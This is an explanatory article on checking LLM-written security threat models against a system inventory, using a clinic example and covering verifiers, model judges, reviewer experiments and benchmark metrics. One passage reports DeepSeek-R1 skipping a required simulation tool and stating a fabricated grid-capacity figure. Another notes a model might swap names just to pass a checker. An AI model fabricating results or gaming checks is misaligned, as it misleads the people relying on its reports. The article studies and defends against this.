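
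| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web server (P1) | Name | Matches P1 |
| Bookings database | Name | Matches D1 |
| Email provider | Name | Matches E2 |
| Session cache | Name | No row |
| P1 queries D1 directly | Connection | No flow |
| P1 to D1 to E2 | Path | Fails at the first step |
| D1 is encrypted | Safeguard | Not stated |

The procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode. A single connection counts as a path with one step.

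```
check(threat, attempt):
    errors = empty list
    questions = empty list
    claims = extract(threat fields and prose)

    for each name in claims:
        if it does not match exactly one inventory row:
            add name to errors

    for each path in claims:
        for each step from a to b:
            if no flow joins a and b:
                add step to errors
                stop checking this path

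    for each safeguard in claims:
        if the element's row does not list it:
            add safeguard to questions

    if errors and attempt < 3: return threat to model
    else if errors or questions: send threat to a person
    else: accept threat
```

On the first attempt, the program returns the threat with two errors, the session cache and the direct connection. The message should state that the model may withdraw the threat. It should not suggest a replacement, because the model might adopt the suggestion just to pass. The model then writes:

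> **Information disclosure.** An attacker who controls the web server (P1) could send requests to the appointment API (P2) that return other patients' appointments from the appointments database (D1). Encryption of D1 limits the harm.

This version follows F2 and F3, so its names and path pass. The encryption still has no source. The program marks the threat as open and sends it to the administrator with the question "Does the clinic encrypt D1?"

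### When the checker is wrong

The checker can reject good threats and accept bad ones.

| Text in a threat | Possible mistake | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "The booking DB" | Rejects D1 because the inventory doesn't list this name | The administrator adds the name to D1's row |
| "The server" | Matches P1 when the text means P2 | Return the threat and ask for an identifier |
| "The attacker's mail server" | Rejects equipment that belongs to the attacker | List the attacker's equipment separately |
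| "Put a firewall in front of P1" | Treats a recommendation as a claim about the clinic | Keep recommendations in their own field |
| "The clinic has no session cache" | Rejects a correct statement | Record whether the text asserts or denies the component |

A person should approve new names. If the model could add them, it might make "session cache" an accepted name for D1, and the checker would then accept the cache in every later threat. Matching names by similar spelling is also risky, because "web cache" is close to "web client".

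Returning a threat to the model for correction can cause the same error as constrained decoding, because the model might replace "session cache" with "appointments database" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. If a correction changes only a name, the program should send it to a person.

Another weakness of the connection check is that a data flow diagram shows the connections a system uses, but an attacker may be able to open others. If P1 and D1 share a network, someone who controls P1 might reach D1 directly even though the clinic's software never does. The program correctly rejects "P1 queries D1 directly" as a description of the clinic, but the conditional version, "if the network allows it, an attacker on P1 could connect to D1", is worth asking the administrator about.

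The checker also misses any mistake in the inventory. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006), in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security*, warned that diagrams may not show every entry point in the finished software. The checker could therefore reject a real threat because its entry point was never recorded, so someone should review rejected threats from time to time. If several mention the same component, the inventory may be missing a row.

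The tool in *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data* (2025) checks that vulnerabilities, attack techniques and safeguards exist in official catalogues before analysts see them. Like other catalogue lookups, this removes made-up identifiers but not components the clinic lacks.

### A model that skipped its tool

A check helps only if it runs. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an AI agent that assesses whether a power grid can take a new connection, such as a solar farm or a data centre, and is supposed to get its figures from simulation tools. When asked for the largest load that one point on a test grid could carry, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 megawatts without running the simulation tool, which gives a limit of 3.9 megawatts.

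Shamseldein added three defences. The prompt forbids the model from stating figures that did not come from a simulation or a published standard. Ordinary code detects questions about capacity and runs the simulation itself, so the model can't skip it. After the model answers, another program searches the response for phrases such as "50 MW" and adds a warning if no analysis tool ran during that turn.

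The last defence would miss a figure written in an unexpected way. It also checks only whether a tool ran, so a made-up number can pass if the model used a tool for something else in the same turn. A threat-modelling program would have the same fault if it accepted every claim in a threat because one claim cited a valid row.

It is unclear how much the added code reduced fabrication. With the second and third defences turned off, Shamseldein gave DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 eight capacity questions each. Both models used the tool every time, and the scanner found no made-up figures that those defences could have prevented.

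A different rule in the same system had a clearer effect. Code now prompts the user for missing details before the model starts work. On 15 incomplete requests, DeepSeek-V3's agent responded correctly to 2 before the change and all 15 after it. The test is small, but it supports putting required steps in the surrounding program, so the clinic's program should run the verifier on every threat instead of offering it to the model as an optional tool.

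Grid-Mind is designed to send a case to a person by default when a simulation fails, an input is missing or the system can't trace a figure. The clinic's program can do the same with a claim it can't match to the configuration.

### How ThreatForest checks its output

*ThreatForest*, built by a team at Amazon Web Services, puts a verifier after every stage of threat modelling. First, a scanner reads a code repository, including its file structure, its list of software packages and the files that define its cloud services. A language model then uses this information to summarise the application's technologies, services, login methods and data flows. The verifier checks that every required field of the summary is filled in, but not that the contents are true.

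A model then writes threats from the summary. Each threat consists of a sentence with set parts, such as the attacker, action and impact, and separate fields, including a list of affected components. A second verifier checks the format and that the threat refers to components in the summary.

Other models turn each threat into an attack tree, match the tree's steps to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods), and propose safeguards. The verifiers for these stages check that the parts link together. For example, a safeguard must refer to a technique the tool has already listed.

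When output fails, the program sends it back to the model that wrote it. Four stages allow up to two retries each. A run without errors takes 12 steps, so the most that these retries should require is:

12 + (4 × 2) = 20 steps

The team set the limit at 32 to leave some room. A run that reaches the limit stops with a partial result, so it can't loop forever.

People can correct the work when they review the scanner's summary, when they answer model-generated questions about the application, and finally when they review the threats. During the threat review, the tool prompts them to check whether each threat makes sense, whether its priority is right, whether it is a false positive, and whether any threats are missing.

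The team tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications for factory equipment, shared logins, an AI chatbot, healthcare data, access management, meeting transcription and travel booking. All the language-model work used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. A panel of models scored the results from 0 to 1. The 84 threat statements averaged 0.72 for relevance to the application but 0.59 for technical accuracy. The most common defect the panel found was a reference to a component missing from the scanner's summary, an error the second verifier should prevent.

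### Why absent components got through

The verifier may read only the list of affected components. The paper doesn't describe a check on the threat's wording, so a threat with a valid list could still describe an invented component.

The rule may also be too loose. According to the paper, the verifier "ensures each threat references components identified in the scanner context". A threat that names one valid component could pass this check even if it also names an invented one.

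Some of the flagged components may have been real. The panel judged each threat against the scanner's summary, so if the scanner overlooked a cache in the repository, a correct reference to it would look like an invention. The team could test all three explanations by checking whether each component flagged as absent appears in the list, in the wording or in the original code.

The attack trees have a separate weakness. ThreatForest estimates how likely each attack step is to succeed. If a step mentions technology missing from the summary, ThreatForest lowers the estimate but keeps the step. Steps that state preconditions always receive a probability of 1, so an invented claim such as "the cache has no password" would count as certain if the model labelled it as a precondition.

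The human reviews might have caught some of these errors, but the paper doesn't report how many threats the reviewers changed or removed. According to the paper, the verifiers catch only structural faults, such as missing fields and invalid references, so human reviewers have to catch errors of meaning.

### ThreatForest against a single request

The team also asked the same model to produce the whole threat model in a single request. It had the same tools for reading the repository and the same output format, but no verifiers or retries.

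| Average result | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statement score | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack tree score | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Safeguard score | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different attack techniques per application | 89 | About 29 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The single request scored higher on threat statements but covered much less. The comparison doesn't show whether the component check helped, because the two versions differ in many ways and the team did not measure how often either one invented something. A better test would run ThreatForest once with the check and once without it, keep everything else the same, and count the absent components in each output.

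The single request produced no made-up technique identifiers for any of the seven applications, so a catalogue lookup would have found none to remove. This is another reason to spend the effort on checking components.

### What model judges add

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output. ThreatForest used a panel of three: one reviewed the work critically, another looked for content that didn't fit the application's technologies, and the third looked for omissions and inventions. A fourth model reviewed their scores and could confirm them or lower them, but only by naming a specific defect. The panel found components that had passed the code verifiers but weren't in the application, so judges can catch errors that code misses.

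A judge can also assess meaning. Suppose the administrator confirms that the clinic encrypts D1, and the model marks the corrected threat as mitigated. Code will accept the safeguard because it is now in the inventory. A judge might notice that P2 needs readable appointments to answer requests, so encrypting the stored data doesn't stop an attacker who obtains the appointments through P2. It might also recognise "the place where the website remembers who is logged in" as an unnamed cache.

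*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) gives an example from security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts. Its model judge criticised a report that dismissed an alert partly because "the affected product is not in use". The report gave no details of the organisation's systems to support that claim. Code could look up the product in an inventory, but it could not easily detect that the dismissal depended on an unsupported claim.

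However, judges can ignore the facts they receive. *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (Mbaka, 2024) found that ChatGPT rated false threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. Current models are much more capable, but the team should still test its judge on threats that contradict the inventory.

Judges may also share the writer's blind spots. Two models that have both learned that web applications usually have caches may both overlook an invented one. A judge from another company helps only if it has learned different habits. In the ThreatForest evaluation, an independent judge from another model family scored 56 sampled items. On the five-level scales, its score was within one level of the panel's 97.6% of the time, but matched exactly only about half the time. This is reasonable evidence that the panel was not unusually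 generous, but not that the panel or the independent judge found every invented detail.

The judges and the writer can also rely on the same faulty source. ThreatForest's panel used the same scanner summary as the model that wrote the threats. If the scanner had invented a cache, a threat about it would have looked correct to every judge. A judge should therefore see the original design note or code as well as the inventory, and quote the line that supports its decision.

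*LLM-Assisted TARA*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, divides the checking of finished threat analyses for cars between code and a language model. Fixed rules check that the analysis is complete and that its items link to one another, while the model explains the findings and looks for inconsistencies. The tool's agreement with experts rose from 51.9% to 74.1% over several rounds of revision. The developers made those revisions in response to experts, so the tool may do less well on new analyses. Experts still had to decide questions that depended on the architecture or on evidence outside the documents.

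At the clinic, the verifier should run before the judge, and the judge should not be able to override its result. If the inventory has no cache but the judge's output says clinics usually have one, that is a reason to ask the administrator rather than accept the threat.

### Experiments with human reviewers

People may not catch what the software misses. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned an experiment on how well people separate real threats from false ones. They published this registered report before collecting the main results, and it includes a pilot with 41 master's students.

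Each student judged 20 threats to two systems, and half of the threats were false. Some students received a data flow diagram, some could ask ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo for advice, some had both and some had neither. The table shows the average number of threats that each group accepted as real.

| Extra material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
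| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with only ChatGPT accepted more real threats than those without help, but also more false ones. They judged 14.7 of the 20 threats correctly, compared with 14.3 for those without help. Students with both judged 10.7 correctly, barely more than the 10 they would have got by accepting everything.

All the students with access to ChatGPT followed its first piece of advice, which Mbaka and Tuma suggest may explain the extra false positives. Most of these students were new to security or had only attended some lectures, the groups were small, and the model is now very old. The pilot is a reason to be wary of over-reliance, but it doesn't measure how often professionals make this mistake.

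The false threats also differ from the Redis threat. In one example, an outsider submits malicious code to a GitHub repository. Mbaka and Tuma classify this threat as false because owners can set rules that block such changes, but an owner might not have turned those rules on. Unless the description states that the rules are active, the threat should stay in the model, marked as conditional on their being off. The experiment therefore tests whether people can judge if an attack would work, which is a broader skill than noticing that a component doesn't exist.

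Mbaka (2025), *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, is a presentation that gives the results of the full experiment under the title "Less is more". Mbaka reports that some extra material was no better than none, that more was no better than some, and that diagrams and model advice were equivalent. The slides include no scores or number of participants, and don't make clear whether "equivalent" refers to people's performance or to how useful they found the material. The original plan was to test equivalence only for perceived usefulness.

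*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 98 students in two countries. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they told real threats from fabricated ones. Yet students considered data flow diagrams more useful when they had both types of diagram. Asking reviewers whether a display helps them is therefore a poor way to test whether it does.

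### What reviewers should see

These experiments suggest that giving reviewers a whole diagram or a model's opinion isn't enough. A more promising approach is to show only the evidence for the claim in question, although none of the experiments tested this. For the corrected clinic threat, the administrator might see:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to judge | "Encryption of D1 limits the harm." |
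| Inventory row | D1, appointments database; safeguards not stated |
| Source of the row | Deployment file, line 16 |
| Passed | Names and path |
| Not confirmed | Encryption |
| Questions | Does the clinic encrypt D1? If so, would that stop this attack? |
| Choices | Confirm and add a source, remove the claim, or leave it open |

The entry for passed checks should name each check, because a general label such as "verified" could lead the administrator to assume that someone had confirmed the encryption too. The display should also hide the model judge's opinion until the administrator has made a first decision. Otherwise, the administrator may follow the first advice available, as the students did.

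Reviewers should see claimed safeguards before other unresolved claims, because wrongly accepting a safeguard can leave a weakness unfixed. The program can correct most wrong names without reviewers, which gives them more time for questions that require knowledge of the clinic.

The team can test its reviewers by adding a few threats it knows are false, including one with an invented safeguard. If the reviewers approve them, the list may be too long or the evidence too hard to read. The program has to label these test threats internally and remove them before anyone opens a ticket.

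## Measuring how faithful and how complete the result is

Checks and reviews remove some ungrounded references, but a team has to count the remaining ones to know how well its process works. It also has to measure what the threat model leaves out, because a tool can reduce its errors by writing less.

### What to count

For this purpose, a reference is any claim that the clinic has a particular component, connection, setting or safeguard. Recommendations and conditions such as "if the clinic encrypts D1" don't count, because they don't assert anything about the clinic. Four error rates and one measure of completeness cover most of what a team needs:

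- Ungrounded reference rate = ungrounded references ÷ all references
- Affected threat rate = threats with at least one ungrounded reference ÷ all threats
- Connection error rate = unsupported connections ÷ all claimed connections
- Safeguard error rate = unsupported safeguards ÷ all claimed safeguards
- Coverage = element and category pairs addressed ÷ pairs due for review

For the clinic, the pairs due for review are the 31 STRIDE questions. A question counts as addressed if the threat model lists a threat for it or has a "none found" that a reviewer accepts. Without the reviewer, a threat model could reach full coverage with "none found" for all 31 questions.

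The team also needs a rule for counting references. "The Redis session cache, which does not require a password" could count as one reference or several. Either choice is reasonable, but rates based on different rules are not comparable.

### A worked measurement

The numbers in this example are made up. A model writes 20 threats for the clinic, and these threats contain 46 references. A program compares each reference with the inventory and flags 9 that don't match exactly.

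A reviewer finds that 4 of the 9 are aliases, such as "booking DB" for D1 and "mail service" for E2. The strict match gives an error rate of 9/46, or 19.6%, but the real rate is 5/46, or 10.9%. The 5 ungrounded references appear in 4 threats:

| Threat | Ungrounded references |
|---|---|
| An attacker deletes appointments through the administration page. | Administration page |
| An attacker poses as the clinic's identity provider. | Identity provider |
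| An attacker on P1 queries D1 directly, but encryption of D1 limits the harm. | Flow from P1 to D1; encryption of D1 |
| A stranger tries to view appointments, but the login check on P1 prevents it. | Login check |

The affected threat rate is therefore 4/20, or 20%. Splitting the references by kind shows where the errors are.

| Kind | References | Ungrounded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 32 | 2 | 6.3% |
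| Connections | 10 | 1 | 10.0% |
| Safeguards | 4 | 2 | 50.0% |
| All | 46 | 5 | 10.9% |

Half of the claimed safeguards have no source. The overall rate hides this because the threat model mentions so few of them.

The team then restricts what the model can write and generates the threat model again. The new version also has 20 threats and 46 references, and the reviewer finds no ungrounded ones. However, coverage falls from 24 of the 31 questions (77.4%) to 19 (61.3%).

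Whether that is a real loss depends on which answers disappeared. If the four faulty threats were the only answers to four questions, the original version had 20 sound answers, and the restrictions removed one of them. If all five lost answers were sound, the restrictions have made the model too cautious. In both cases, a program can list the 12 unanswered questions and put them to the model again, which is much easier than finding an invented login check in free text.

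### What a count of zero shows

Finding no errors in 46 references doesn't mean that the model never makes them. If each reference has the same probability p of being ungrounded, and the references are independent, the chance of finding none is:

(1 − p)⁴⁶

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of observations:

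3 ÷ 46 ≈ 6.5%

The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 6.3%, so the true error rate could still be about 1 in 15. The team would need to check about 300 references without finding an error to bring the limit down to 1%.

Even that limit is optimistic, because references in a threat model are not independent. A model may assume in one run that the clinic has a cache and mention it in five threats, then never mention one in another run. Counting the 20 threats instead of the references gives a limit of 3/20, or 15% of threats, but the threats are not independent either, because they come from the same run on the same system. The team would learn more from more runs on more systems than from a longer threat model of the clinic.

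A person, or at least a different program, should do the final count instead of the verifier that rejects ungrounded threats, because the verifier will report zero even if the text contains errors it can't detect. The person counting should also check that each real element fits the claim made about it. When constrained decoding moves a threat from an invented cache to the real database, the ungrounded reference rate falls, but the threat is still wrong.

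### Why one score is not enough

An empty threat model contains no ungrounded references, so it is perfectly faithful. Its coverage is zero.

Averaging the two measures doesn't solve the problem. If faithfulness is 1 minus the ungrounded reference rate, the clinic's original threat model scores (0.891 + 0.774) ÷ 2 = 0.83 and the restricted version scores (1 + 0.613) ÷ 2 = 0.81. The original scores slightly higher even though it includes the invented login check.

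Broader quality scores can hide even more. *ThreatForest*'s threats averaged 0.72 for relevance, although their most common defect was referring to components the system didn't have. Huang and colleagues counted ASTRAL's "valid" trust boundaries without a list of the correct ones to compare them with.

A better approach is to set limits on errors and then choose the version with the highest coverage within those limits. The clinic might allow no unsupported safeguards but accept an ungrounded reference rate of up to 2%, because it can tolerate a few invented targets more easily.

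### Comparing restrictions fairly

To find out which restriction helps, a team should change one restriction at a time and keep the systems and the model the same. Elastic, a security software company, follows this principle when it compares models for investigating security alerts. It keeps the agent, tools, data and prompts the same, and removes the models' names before judging the answers.

A test of restrictions would keep the AI model fixed instead. It might compare a plain prompt with four versions that each add one restriction: inventory rules, questions chosen by code, an output schema or a verifier. Since restrictions can affect one another, a sixth version should combine them all. Running all six versions five times on each of ten systems would produce 300 threat models. That is too many to review in full, so reviewers could judge a random sample from each version.

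Repeated runs are essential for separating real differences from chance variation. *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026), which tests tools that find security designs in code, ran each model once per setting and acknowledges that some of the differences it reports may be variation between runs. Two reduced versions of its tool differed from each other as much as they differed from the full version.

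*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) is a better template for the clinic's test. The researchers had GPT-5.3-Codex write the server software for a tennis-court booking service three times under each of three conditions, then ran 221 tests that the model had not seen.

| Security information in the prompt | Failed tests in each run |
|---|---|
| None | 50, 50, 48 |
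| General security standard | 42, 43, 42 |
| Security model of this application | 36, 37, 36 |

The gaps between conditions are much larger than the gaps between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grynets and colleagues caution that three runs are too few to describe the variation fully, and they tested only one application. The tests measured the code's behaviour, so they don't show whether the security model contained invented parts.

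Reviewers should not know which version they are judging. Removing labels may not be enough, because a restricted threat model full of identifiers such as P1 is easy to recognise. A program could put every claim into the same format, shuffle the claims and show each one beside the inventory. This would also help with a problem that Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* describes: language models write confidently and at tedious length, which bores readers and makes the text hard to judge. Two reviewers should work separately and report how often they agree, since Gehrig's raters often disagreed about what a description supported.

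The team should also vary the wording of the system descriptions, because a restriction that works with only one phrasing of the clinic's description isn't much use. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Appsec Roundup* (2025) points out that language models react strongly to very small changes in wording.

### Planted tests

An AI may have few opportunities to invent a particular component when it writes ordinary threat models. A planted test deliberately creates such an opportunity, so the team knows in advance what to look for.

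One kind removes a component from the description. The clinic's team could delete the email provider (E2), its flow (F4) and every mention of email, then generate 20 threat models and calculate:

Return rate = runs in which the component reappears as a fact ÷ all runs

A question such as "Does the clinic email its patients?" is a good response and shouldn't count as the provider reappearing. If the provider never reappears in 20 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15% on how often it would. This estimate is sounder than one based on references within a single threat model because the runs are separate. It applies only to this description and component.

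The test needs two comparisons. First, the team should check that the model writes about email when given the full description, because a model that always ignores email would pass the removal test for the wrong reason. Second, the team should remove something unusual, such as a machine that prints appointment cards. If the model often mentions email after it has been removed but never mentions the removed printer, it is probably adding what clinics usually have. If it mentions both, the description may still contain clues about them.

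Another planted test describes an unusual system that lacks a common part. For example, a clinic might let patients book without logging in and have staff copy each booking into a paper diary instead of a database. Any threat that assumes patient passwords or a database exist would then be an error. Kourani and colleagues tested models in a similar way with reversed business processes.

The team should write two versions of this description. One states that there is no database, which tests whether the model contradicts the configuration. The other doesn't mention a database, which tests whether the model adds one anyway. To test for invented safeguards, the team can leave out encryption and count the runs in which the output describes it as already in place.

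A separate blog post from May 2025, also titled *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, describes an informal test with gaps of this kind. The author gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a deliberately vague description of a fictional nutrition application that omitted protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The model correctly treated stolen administrator passwords as a serious threat. But only one person judged the output, and the prompt encouraged the model to consider concerns that the description didn't mention, so the test isn't a reliable measure of how much the model invents. The author's earlier threat models of the same application were also public, and Gemini may have learned from them. Planted tests should therefore use unpublished systems.

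The Deception Benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, tests whether models can distinguish real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky, using 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages. It covers the same tendency to report a familiar problem that isn't there. However, the model can see the safe code, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it reports problems with something absent, such as a removed email provider.

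### Tests on deliberately vulnerable applications

In 2026, Adamov and colleagues compared ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. They tested both on two applications that contain deliberate security flaws for people to practise finding. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, a banking application, has 63.

Both tools received architecture diagrams, data flow diagrams and descriptions, but not the lists of vulnerabilities. For VulnBank, the researchers also ran ThreMoLIA with additional project documentation. They combined the results of three ThreMoLIA runs in each configuration and ran Microsoft's tool once per application. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

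| Application | Tool | Known vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 (57.1%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 46 of 63 (73.0%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some extra documentation | 54 of 63 (85.7%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more extra documentation | 52 of 63 (82.5%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 (92.1%) |
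| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |

Much of the difference on VulnBank came from its AI customer-support feature. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities there, and the best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all 10.

This is good evidence about omissions because a known vulnerability is really in the application, whereas an expert's list of threats may be incomplete. The evaluation still depends on an expert's judgement of what matches, and GPT-5 may have seen these public applications in training. The researchers renamed both applications to reduce that risk, but a model might still recognise their designs.

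Known vulnerabilities are much less useful for measuring invention, because threats that match none of them, including any that depend on a cache VulnBank doesn't have, don't affect the score. A threat can also match a known flaw and still contain an invented part. For example, "an attacker steals session identifiers from the Redis cache" might count as finding a real session flaw.

Adamov and colleagues don't report how many hallucinated threats ThreMoLIA's removal step caught or missed before scoring. Merging two results covered 4 more vulnerabilities than the better one alone, but the merged result would also contain any hallucinated threats left in either one.

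The same applications have public code, so reviewers could use them to test directly for invented components. They could look up every component a threat mentions and count the ones missing from the code, both before and after ThreMoLIA's removal step. Microsoft's tool would be a useful comparison, since it builds its threats around elements the user has drawn.

### Other benchmarks

In April 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues wrote that no agreed benchmark existed for evaluating a threat model. Several benchmarks have appeared since, but they mostly measure agreement with a reference list. Verreydt and colleagues likewise note that most evaluations rely on precision and recall.

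*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak et al., 2025) tested six models on 100 cloud systems for which experts had written threat models. The project took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. Given three examples and code for the system diagram, GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for coverage of the experts' STRIDE threats but only 56.0% for identifying the cloud services involved. A model can therefore agree closely with experts on the threats but much less on which parts of the system they affect.

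Munshi and colleagues report, based on a fall in scores, that smaller models hallucinated more when given examples or diagram code. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for identifying services fell from 24.3% to 12.1% when they added examples to a prompt that already contained the diagram code. Omissions could cause the same fall, and they did not count invented services separately. They could do so easily, because each system comes with the code that defines its services.

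The matching rule can also change a result completely. In another part of their study, Grynets and colleagues had a model write threats for a browser-security system and compared them with a hidden list of 11. The model fully covered 5 and partly covered the other 6:

- Strict score = 5 ÷ 11 = 45.5%
- Weighted score = (5 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 11 = 72.7%
- Relaxed score = (5 + 6) ÷ 11 = 100%

None of these scores would change if the model had also added a threat to a component that the system lacks.

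*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 generated threat models with the work of human experts and novices. The tools did particularly poorly at finding the threats the experts had found. Software matched the threats by similarity of meaning, which makes a large comparison practical. But a threat about stealing sessions from a cache the system doesn't have could closely resemble a valid threat about stealing sessions, so this method might count it as correct.

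In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, Zelenskiy and Sadovykh (2025) used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. Their models also produced plausible threats that were not among those 745, but a threat can be plausible without applying to the system described.

*PIA-Bench* (2026) covers a related task, finding privacy risks in 73 assessments by US government agencies. Its precision score, unlike a recall score, falls when a model lists risks that the agency didn't document. This discourages models from adding risks just to lengthen the list, but it penalises a valid risk that the agency overlooked as heavily as an invented one.

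| Benchmark | Standard for comparison | Separate count of nonexistent components |
|---|---|---|
| Adamov and colleagues | Known vulnerabilities | No |
| Munshi and colleagues | Experts' threat models | No |
| Grynets and colleagues | Hidden list of threats and risks | No |
| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Correct STRIDE categories | No |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Threats from experts and novices | None in the main results |
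| Zelenskiy and Sadovykh | Known threats | None in the main results |
| *PIA-Bench* | Agencies' documented privacy risks | None in the main results |

The closest exception is Pi and colleagues' count of car attack graphs that contain invented elements, but it doesn't give a rate for components alone. Reviewers could fill this gap by checking every component, connection and safeguard in a sample of output from a benchmark that already includes a full system description.
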